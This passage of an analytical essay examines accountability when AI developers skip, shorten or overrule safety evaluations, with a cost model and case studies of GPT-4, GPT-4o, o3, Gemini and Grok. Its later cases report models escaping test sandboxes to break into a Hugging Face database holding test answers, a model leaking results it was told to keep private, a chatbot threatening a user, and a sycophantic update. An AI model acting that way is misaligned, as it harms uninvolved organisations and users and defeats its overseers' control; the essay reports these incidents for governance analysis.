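For simplicity, the calculation also assumes that the approver knows the probabilities, treats a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $5, and bears the same share of any harm whether or not the tests took place. It assumes that the developer acts on a bad result and can fix the flaw at no further cost. Assuming a free repair makes testing look better than it is. If a repair took another 100 days, it would cost $200 million, and the 3% chance of needing one would add $6 million to the expected cost of testing. The threshold would rise to 43%, and the signed record would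 no longer be enough.

Some people expect legal liability to make developers careful. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, cited the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue AI agents when he opposed a proposal to slow AI development. In the example, liability works by raising the approver's share, which requires evidence of who decided what. A large fine that a court is unlikely to impose on the right party may deter less than a smaller one that is nearly certain.

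### "Nobody knew"

In practice, tests create evidence that helps people trace a decision. Suppose the signed record exists only if the company completes the tests, so that the chance of tracing the decision is 90% after testing and 50% after skipping. With testing, the chance of a flaw getting through would be 2% (5% × 40%), leaving $40 million of expected harm. The approver would bear 36% of that, or $14.4 million, plus $20 million for the delay, for a total of $34.4 million. An approver who skips the tests bears 20% of the full $100 million of expected harm, or $20 million. Skipping now saves the approver $14.4 million, compared with $8 million when there was no record at all. A developer that documents the tests it runs but not the ones it drops gives its executives a further reason to drop tests.

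An approver who can skip a gate has an incentive for deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to find something out because knowing it would be inconvenient. A bad result would force her to delay the launch, pay for a repair or overrule the result where colleagues can see, and she avoids all three if there is no result. If the model then causes harm, she can truthfully say that nobody knew about the flaw.

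She can add that the test might not have found the flaw. In the example, it would have missed the flaw 40% of the time, so nobody can prove that ten more days would have prevented the harm. Her excuse would be even stronger with a less reliable test. If the test caught only 30% of serious flaws, she could argue that running it would probably have made no difference.

Thompson would not excuse the vice-president's ignorance if it was deliberate or negligent, but a forum has to show that she knew what was missing. The line about the expert round is therefore the most important sentence in the head of evaluations' report. If she read it, she knew that nobody had finished checking, even though she didn't know that the model could break into a hospital. An approver who understands this may prefer an oral briefing, because it may leave no written record of what she was told.

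The accusation of deliberate ignorance is easy to overuse. No developer can run every conceivable test, and people cannot deliberately avoid learning about a danger they have never thought of. The accusation fits best when someone dropped a feasible test from the plan.

### Who gets the blame instead

After a public disaster, people look for someone to blame, and those closest to the failure are the easiest to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

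One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within about two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water the operators needed to monitor, and the tank they relied on instead was a misleading indicator. A valve left closed after a routine test two days earlier had made matters worse. It later came out that workers had been instructed to test the valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners and saved the managers time and money. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects to an account that considers only those mistakes.

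The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is more relevant to gates because it involved a certified system. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. All 228 people on board died. Elish explains that under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The standards do not cover how well pilots and software manage the handover together. The autopilot had therefore met its certification requirements, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could be said to have failed. Similarly, if an AI developer's gate tests only the model, an accident that arises from how people use it may look like the user's fault.

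Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The driver failed to brake in time and may have been looking at her phone. But two months after the crash, a preliminary report from federal investigators described failures in Uber's software. The car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever that software was driving. Elish questions whether it was reasonable to expect a person to watch a machine for hours and then take over in an instant.

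Her theory is about people who operate machines, so applying it to testers, who don't operate anything, extends it. Testers are in a similar position, though. The head of evaluations wrote the only technical document about the release, and after the attack a reporter would naturally ask why her team had missed the problem. But she had no power over the release date, which left the tests unfinished.

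The extension isn't needed to cover people who work with a model after its release. A developer that shortens its tests may promise to watch closely for misuse instead. Its monitoring staff then have much the same job as Uber's safety driver, since they must catch in minutes what a test might have found in ten days. The hospital's IT staff could also take some of the blame for leaving a security hole in the network.

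Elish chose her cases to illustrate crumple zones, so they don't show how often crumple zones form. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians, whose only sign of a malfunction was patients reporting pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a widely reported accident. This is a reason to record who approved a release before any accident happens, when nobody is looking for someone to blame.

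### Whether gates dilute responsibility

Gates can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. A company that adds reviewers, forms and committees may end up with everyone's signature on a decision that nobody actually made. Dan Davies calls an arrangement that absorbs the consequences of a decision in this way an "accountability sink". Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reader's note on Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*, gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. A guest arrives to find that the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher, but the guest can't reach the executive who made the cut. In Davies's account, a sink has to prevent what happens to the people affected from influencing how the system runs.

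Formal reviews can also separate approval from responsibility. The think tank FAI applies Davies's term to the National Environmental Policy Act, the American law that requires environmental reviews of many projects. FAI complains that people who want to build face years of delay and thousands of pages of paperwork, and get little explanation. An AI developer could create a similar problem with a 300-page safety file that every reviewer assumes another has read.

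A committee is most dangerous when its members share the blame but each feel the full pressure to launch. Suppose that four people in the worked example approve the release together and divide the 36% share equally. Testing then saves each of them $5.4 million. If they also divide the $20 million cost of delay, each loses $5 million by waiting, so each still prefers to test. But if they report to a chief executive who will be as angry with each of them as with a single approver, each may feel the full $20 million cost and only a quarter of the blame, and all four would then vote to skip the test.

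Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. A reviewer who cannot stop or alter a release may still be accountable for the quality of the review, but someone else has to be accountable for the release.

In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Dan Davies takes up an argument by Bovens and Paul 't Hart about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which can be explained by individual engineering decisions, poor communication between organisations, NASA's launch policy or the politics of its budget. Davies thinks that all these explanations can be true at once, and that people tend to choose the level of analysis that finds the culprit they want. He believes that managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, but that others appear simply because an organisation makes decisions on a large scale, and nobody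 can have the same relationship with a system as with a person.

This is a good objection to the idea that a record can reveal the single cause of a disaster, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that someone should answer for the decision to release. The invented hospital's losses have causes at every level, including market pressure not to wait ten days. Its managers can accept that and still ask the vice-president why she signed. The objection does show that a gate can make matters worse if it adds signatures without giving any signatory the power to refuse.

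### Learning by releasing

A different objection is that developers learn more from releasing a model than from testing it. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Release also gives society time to adapt. On this view, a developer that tests a model for another ten days may learn less than it would by releasing it.

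OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods after seeing unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. They turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When they replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they still missed to be low severity. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

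OpenAI was assessing its own repairs, but the conclusion is plausible, since ten days in a laboratory are unlikely to reveal everything that millions of users will try. That doesn't justify leaving out the tests, which OpenAI itself calls essential. OpenAI credits its success to a limited, monitored deployment that staff could pause, and those conditions don't always hold. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in the same month, as Constantin reported.

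Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in OpenAI's statement, which he argued tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Davies's account of Challenger describes a similar change at NASA, from stopping a launch if anyone had a concern to launching unless someone could identify a specific danger. Under a rule like that, skipping a test favours release because it removes a chance to find a danger that would justify stopping.

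MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. No one would be left to learn from such a mistake. The argument is strong for a disaster of that kind but much weaker for a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice, so its force depends largely on which of these the next release resembles.

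David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI in 2026 drew attention partly because of his job there. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches before resigning. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* quotes his claim that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures".

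In an interview published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that the approach had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. He compared this with an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other checks will catch the error.

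An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in a statement carried by The Indian Express, that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The 2026 pauses support the second claim. Robinson was well placed to see how launches affected safety reporting, but his account of the culture is one person's testimony. The quoted criticisms also don't identify a specific gate that OpenAI skipped.

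Both sides agree that tests miss things. Asianet Newsable reports that Robinson also argues that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release. The two sides disagree mainly about how bad the failures will be and whether the developer can contain them. In the worked example, testing is worth its $20 million only if the possible harm is above about $667 million. If a small preview could cause at most $200 million of harm, testing would avoid only $6 million of it, so it would make sense to start the preview and learn from it. If the model can cause $2 billion of harm before anyone notices, or the developer has published the model's weights, there is little case for learning by release.

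OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. The Free Press Journal reports that, in an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

Early release also affects who bears the consequences of a model's mistakes. When OpenAI's staff try out a model internally, most of those consequences fall on the company that chose to run the experiment, whereas the hospital in the invented case never agreed to take part in one. A developer that releases a model to learn from it can still name a risk owner, write down what it does not yet know and say what would make it stop. If it does none of these things, it's hard to tell iterative deployment from shortened testing.

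### When responsibility stays clear

A bypass does not have to create an accountability gap. Suppose the vice-president had written to the board before the launch to say that the expert tests were unfinished, that the model might help criminals break into networks, and that she was releasing it anyway because a competitor was about to launch. Suppose she had also promised to answer for the result and to withdraw the model after the first confirmed attack. The hospital would still have lost four days, and her decision might still have been bad. But nobody would need an investigation to find out who made it, and she could not claim she had been unaware that the tests were unfinished.

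A bypass takes this form most easily when someone overrules a warning, provided a written record of the warning remains. An exemption or a rule change can also take this form if the person responsible names the model and accepts the risk. Approval based on weaker evidence takes it less easily, because an approver who openly says the evidence is weaker has more or less asked for a waiver.

Openness only helps if somebody is entitled to question the decision. The board could have asked the vice-president why ten days mattered so much, but if she had only put a memo in her own files, no one could have questioned her about it unless they happened to find it. To be responsible for the decision, she must also have had the power to delay. If the chief executive had already fixed the date and told her to sign, the record would clearly name someone who could not have changed the decision.

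## AI models whose evaluations were avoided, shortened or overruled

The facts of real cases are less clear than those of the invented company, where the only dispute is over who should answer for what happened. Outsiders have pieced together the real cases from accounts by former employees and anonymous staff, testimony in a lawsuit and, once, a developer's own post-mortem. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI. That may be partly because more of its staff have talked to reporters and its executives have testified under oath, so the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI bypasses gates more often than its competitors.

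### GPT-4 in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes for a joint gate, the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through the joint process.

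An early version of GPT-4 had already reached the public without that review. In 2022, Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose (2024), a reporter for The New York Times, that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

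Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald republished the article with his denial in it. After The New York Times published the story, Shaw reversed himself, saying that further research had shown that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial on some of a product's users.) He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said it gave its approval later.

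The evidence for this bypass is unusually good because Microsoft, which ran the test, first denied the claim and then confirmed the main part of it. The reversal also suggests that Microsoft kept poor records, or at least that its spokesman could not easily find them. More than a year after the test, the company had to research which model it had shown to the public. With a decision record listing the exact version and the approver's name, Microsoft could have answered Roose's question in a few minutes.

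Shaw did not claim that the trial was too small to count as a release, although Microsoft's 2023 description of the gate leaves that possibility open and the rules may have been looser in 2022. He said that a "predecessor" to the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. The board may have changed its name or membership, but it is unclear which body should have reviewed the Indian test.

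Users of a search engine bore the effects. Fortune (2023) describes an exchange in India between an early version of the chatbot and a user named Gupta. The chatbot wrote, "You cannot report me to anyone", and when Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called this a "futile and desperate attempt". The trial used GPT-4 in only some results, so this conversation may not have involved it. It is also uncertain whether a review would have caught the problem.

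Months later, Roose had his own disturbing conversation with the chatbot, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". This is the usual argument for releasing a model to learn how it behaves. But Microsoft had already released a version in India, where, according to Fortune, a user had encountered much the same behaviour. For a company to learn from such a trial, someone with the power to delay the wider launch has to read the findings. Semafor criticized Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test in India or what it might have learned from it.

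Roose's article names nobody at Microsoft who approved the test. A spokesman commented on it in 2024, and only because a former employee of another company had spoken to a newspaper. OpenAI's board of directors could have asked about the test much earlier, but it apparently did not know about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an investigation by The New Yorker in which an employee took a director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the episode "was kind of completely ignored". It is unclear from the passages Mowshowitz quotes when Altman learned of the test, so he may not have known about it when he briefed the board.

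The directors had other reasons to doubt what they heard about safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that OpenAI's board "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without any real communication with the board, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI's board was a forum with the power to impose consequences, but it depended on the actor for information.

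### The exemption that Mira Murati checked

A second dispute about the Deployment Safety Board came up in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

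Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. A report on the site Sarkariforms describes a deposition in which McCauley accused Altman of dishonesty about that model's launch, an accusation that also involved OpenAI's legal department. Futurism's *Under Oath* gives a similar account of Murati's testimony. Several outlets reported the same deposition, which makes it more likely that she said these things, but their reports are not further evidence that her claims about Altman are true.

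Altman disputed the testimony in general terms. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that he rejected depictions of him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he said this during a cross-examination in which Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and others to attack his credibility. His reply implicitly disputes Murati's claim but does not give his version of the conversation about the safety board.

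Murati's evidence is strongest on what Altman told her, since she was there and spoke under oath. She knew the legal department's position only through Kwon. Kwon may have given narrower advice, for example about what Microsoft's contract required, and Altman may have overstated or misunderstood it. Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI, which gives her a reason to be critical. But The Standard reports that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the board to justify removing him, so she was hardly hostile to him in 2023.

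No verdict could have settled whether one model needed a safety review. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's charitable purpose, and a jury could decide that claim without ruling on the review.

If Murati is right, this was an attempted exemption that failed and had no effect on users. It failed because the person who heard the claim was senior enough to question the chief executive and knew the lawyer concerned. An engineer who heard from Altman that the lawyers had cleared a model would probably have gone ahead. If nobody had been allowed to rely on an exemption until the person granting it had signed it, the disagreement between Altman and Kwon would have come out without anyone having to investigate.

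### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had introduced the previous year. If the risks were high enough, the framework called for outside auditors and human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates.

Three anonymous people told The Washington Post that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. According to the Post's article, which the Sun Journal republished, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Fortune (2024), also citing anonymous sources, later put the time for safety testing at nine days. The sources may have differed in what they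 counted as testing.

OpenAI did not dispute that the tests took about a week. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously as the company's representative, said a week was enough to complete them. He conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests, and said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

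The representative gives a fairly good argument that a short test can still be careful. His team spent several weeks on practice runs and lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. A week of testing with everyone in place can yield more evidence than a month in which people wait for equipment. But preparation helps less with surprises, because an evaluator who gets a strange result on the sixth day may need another week to find out whether it matters.

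OpenAI also had a fallback plan. In April, the representative discussed the tight schedule with company leaders, including Murati, and they agreed that if the evaluations revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the worked example, a bad result hurts the approver because it delays the launch. The fallback would have let OpenAI keep its launch date and still act on a bad result, so it had one less reason to explain the result away.

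However, the preparation included warning the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. A test that finishes on the last possible day may satisfy the rule but leave the assessors too little time to consider the results.

No evidence has emerged that a longer test would have found a dangerous ability in GPT-4o, and employees had expected the model to pass. The case is therefore more useful as an example of how little outsiders can verify than as an example of harm. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Post that the public has no meaningful assurance that companies faithfully follow their internal policies. OpenAI published the model's system card in August 2024, almost three months after the launch, so for most of that time the public had only the company's word that it had followed its policies.

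The published account attributes the May launch date to "leaders" rather than to one person. Murati took part in the fallback plan, but the account does not identify who finally approved the release. A spokesperson and an anonymous employee answered for it. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the representative said his team had resolved, "Let's not do it again."

### Days for o3

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's processes told the Financial Times that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, down from several months. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and some testers had less than a week for their safety checks. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

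OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts could be true. Automated tests that take a day can replace manual ones that took a month, and GPT-4 was an unfamiliar kind of model, whereas by 2025 OpenAI had years of experience with its successors. The six-month figure for GPT-4 also doesn't measure how many hours people worked. But automation mostly speeds up tests that developers already know how to write. The tester who found new dangers in GPT-4 after two months was presumably doing slower work, and OpenAI did not explain in its answer what replaced that work. METR, which tested o3 before its release, noted that it had relatively little time and tried only simple ways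 of setting the model up to do tasks. It thought more effort might reveal greater abilities.

The Financial Times also reported complaints that OpenAI often tested earlier versions, called checkpoints, rather than the final model. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. If so, testing the checkpoints instead lost little, but somebody still has to show that the later changes made no difference. Otherwise, the checkpoint tests are weaker evidence than tests of the released model would be.

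OpenAI published its 2025 Preparedness Framework a few days after the report and a day before it released o3. A short round of automated tests could comply with the new version. There is no evidence that OpenAI rewrote the framework to accommodate o3, and large companies work on such documents for months. Still, the complaint that OpenAI was abandoning its old standard was now weaker, because that standard was no longer in force.

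As with GPT-4o, no publicly known harm has been traced to the shorter tests. The company answered the complaint, but neither its reply nor the eight sources identified who had set the deadline.

### An update that "felt" slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after overruling its own testers' doubts. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes this decision and lists behaviours that can do more damage than flattery: validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

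Before an update like this, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities, checked it for serious dangers and had experienced staff talk to it. It then compared the new version with the old one on a small number of users (A/B testing). The automated evaluations looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. But some of the experienced staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation that measured it.

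The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and an unfavourable feeling. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The favourable A/B test results were less independent of the model's training than they appeared. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured, in effect, whether users liked the result. Because people often like flattery, at least at first, the test was poorly suited to finding the fault that this training had created. Testers had noticed the fault but could describe it only vaguely, and decision-makers tend to give vague descriptions less weight than percentages.

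OpenAI's mistake was easier to forgive than ignoring a clear warning, because developers would release very little if they cancelled every launch that made a tester uneasy. But before launching, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt wrong, or spent another week trying to turn their impression into something it could measure.

The update affected ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week and had not chosen it. OpenAI had not announced it properly because it expected the change to be subtle. It adjusted the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own servers. Some families have since sued OpenAI over GPT-4o's effects on users, though their claims concern the model in general, not just the few days of this update.

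Altman acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (caption in Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). OpenAI's post-mortem went much further, explaining the evidence, the choice and the reason for it, which is most of what Bovens asks of an account. But it uses "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell who weighed the testers' doubts against the user data, or whether that person ever spoke to the testers.

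OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to the impressions of people who have used the model. In 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over similar problems, which is consistent with that promise.

### Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google and xAI, Musk's AI company, drew criticism in 2025 for releasing models without publishing their safety results. A missing report does not prove that tests were skipped, because a developer can test a model thoroughly and keep the results private. A developer can also publish a polished system card based on very little testing. A company that has assessed its results but not yet published them has not bypassed its gate.

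Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. In 2023, it had made voluntary commitments to the White House that included publishing reports on significant new public releases. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had carried out safety tests and adversarial red-teaming, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one in mid-April. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, complained that the card was sparse and had come weeks after the model's public release.

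In its explanation, Google treats an experimental release as something less than a release. The distinction matters to the developer, which makes fewer promises about an experimental product and can withdraw it more easily. The label makes no difference to someone who wants to misuse the model or who suffers from its misuse. Google later published a fuller report showing that the model had crossed an early-warning level for cyberattack ability, though not the threshold that would require stronger protection. This result is good evidence that Google had run serious tests, but outsiders would have wanted to know about it promptly.

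In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking international AI safety commitments it had signed in Seoul the year before. Google said it was meeting the commitments. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report on the risks covered by its safety framework.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. Outsiders could not tell from his brief statement how good the tests were or whether anyone had to approve the results. In August, about six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card and a risk management framework. It released Grok 4.1 with a model card in November.

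According to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, Musk admitted at the 2026 trial that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. The lawyer's wording may have confused him, since the usual terms are "system card" and "model card". If it did not, Musk was unfamiliar with the main document his company uses to report publicly on the safety of its models. Such a document could still be accurate, but it is unlikely to have played much part in his decisions.

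Nobody has shown that the late reports caused any harm. For some weeks, customers and researchers had to decide how far to trust each model without seeing the developer's evidence. Both companies later supplied the missing documents, but neither company had to disclose in them who approved the launch.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The most serious case shows that testing a dangerous model without guardrails is itself dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual guardrails, and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

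Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures. The newspaper saw messages containing the warnings, which is good evidence that the employees sent them, but the public has not seen the full exchange. The article discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright and that OpenAI denies the claims.

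This differs from the complaints about GPT-4o and o3 because, on this account, nobody at OpenAI proposed dropping a test. The executives wanted the tests finished on schedule, and the employees thought the tests needed better protection. A company could follow its release gate exactly and still have this problem, because the gate assumes that the model stays where it is until somebody approves its release.

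OpenAI's written rules may not have required what the employees were asking for. The Preparedness Framework made promises about deploying High models and developing Critical ones, and a model still being tested and not yet rated Critical could be covered by neither. The tests were supposed to correct underestimates like the one that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later admitted, but the precautions for the tests depended on an accurate estimate beforehand.

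The published account does not name the executives who replied. Employees told The New York Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered these emails. If the employees are right, though, the person who formally accepts residual risk under the framework, the chief executive or a designee, was not the one managing the danger during tests. In any case, the framework assigns responsibility for the risk of a deployment, and it is much less clear who was responsible for the risk of running the test.

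The breach affected Hugging Face and the other organisations that the models attacked, none of which had agreed to take part. In Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who were not even passengers.

Besides Pachocki's explanation, OpenAI responded through a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who told The New York Times that the company takes safety reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened its protections. In the published remarks, he did not explain why executives had rejected the request for more monitoring, if they had.

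The sources do not establish that haste caused the breach. They show that employees warned about monitoring, that executives reportedly put the schedule first, and that models under test later broke out. To show that it did, an investigator would need to know whether the warnings concerned the same models and test environment, whether the requested monitoring would have caught the escape in time, and whether OpenAI could have installed it by accepting a delay.

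Some of what happened later supports the employees. The monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory after the breach shows that better monitoring was possible. But in September 2026, after OpenAI had slowed down and added safeguards, another model got past them and reached the internet, so the extra time had not been enough. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that models had escaped from tests and attacked other computers, and the reports do not attribute those incidents to executives dismissing warnings to meet a launch date. Pachocki's explanation may also be right, and the cause he gave could easily have combined with haste, since executives who underestimate a model will see little reason to delay its tests.

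Other staff and outside researchers have described a wider pattern of neglect. In Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people say that employees took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Researchers at the security company Hacktron told The New York Times that when they reported a way into OpenAI's systems, the company at first objected to their methods. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they went to such lengths, but he later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

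These accounts make it easier to believe that executives dismissed the two employees' emails. They are weaker evidence about the breach because they mostly concern outsiders getting into OpenAI, whereas the breach involved models getting out. Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI since he resigned, blamed both bad security and careless training that he said had given the models a tendency to behave this way. If he is right about the training, closer monitoring might have stopped the attack without removing its cause.

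OpenAI's record on responding to problems is mixed. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it reported that an internal model had got onto the internet and published test results it had been instructed to keep private. OpenAI had withdrawn the model until its researchers could control it better, although no law required this. But Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. During those weeks, only OpenAI's employees could ask whether its tests were safe, and two of them had apparently already tried to do so.

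### The cases by kind of bypass

The table separates evidence that a bypass took place from evidence that it caused harm. The evidence of harm is weaker in nearly every case.

| Case | Kind of bypass | Evidence of the bypass | Evidence that it caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Release before the report | Strong: Microsoft confirmed that the review came later | Weak: a user met abusive replies, but perhaps not from GPT-4 |
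| Model discussed by Murati, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo | Attempted exemption; the review went ahead | Moderate: sworn testimony, against Altman's general denial | None |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Shortened testing | Strong that the tests took about a week; disputed whether that was too short | None known |
| o3, 2025 | Shortened testing, and possibly weaker evidence from earlier versions | Moderate: eight anonymous sources; OpenAI accepted that times had fallen but defended the quality | None known |
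| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Overruling of a warning | Strong: OpenAI's own account | Strong that the update was sycophantic; uncertain how much harm it did |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | None shown; the public report was late | Strong that the report was late; Google's later results indicate serious testing | None known |
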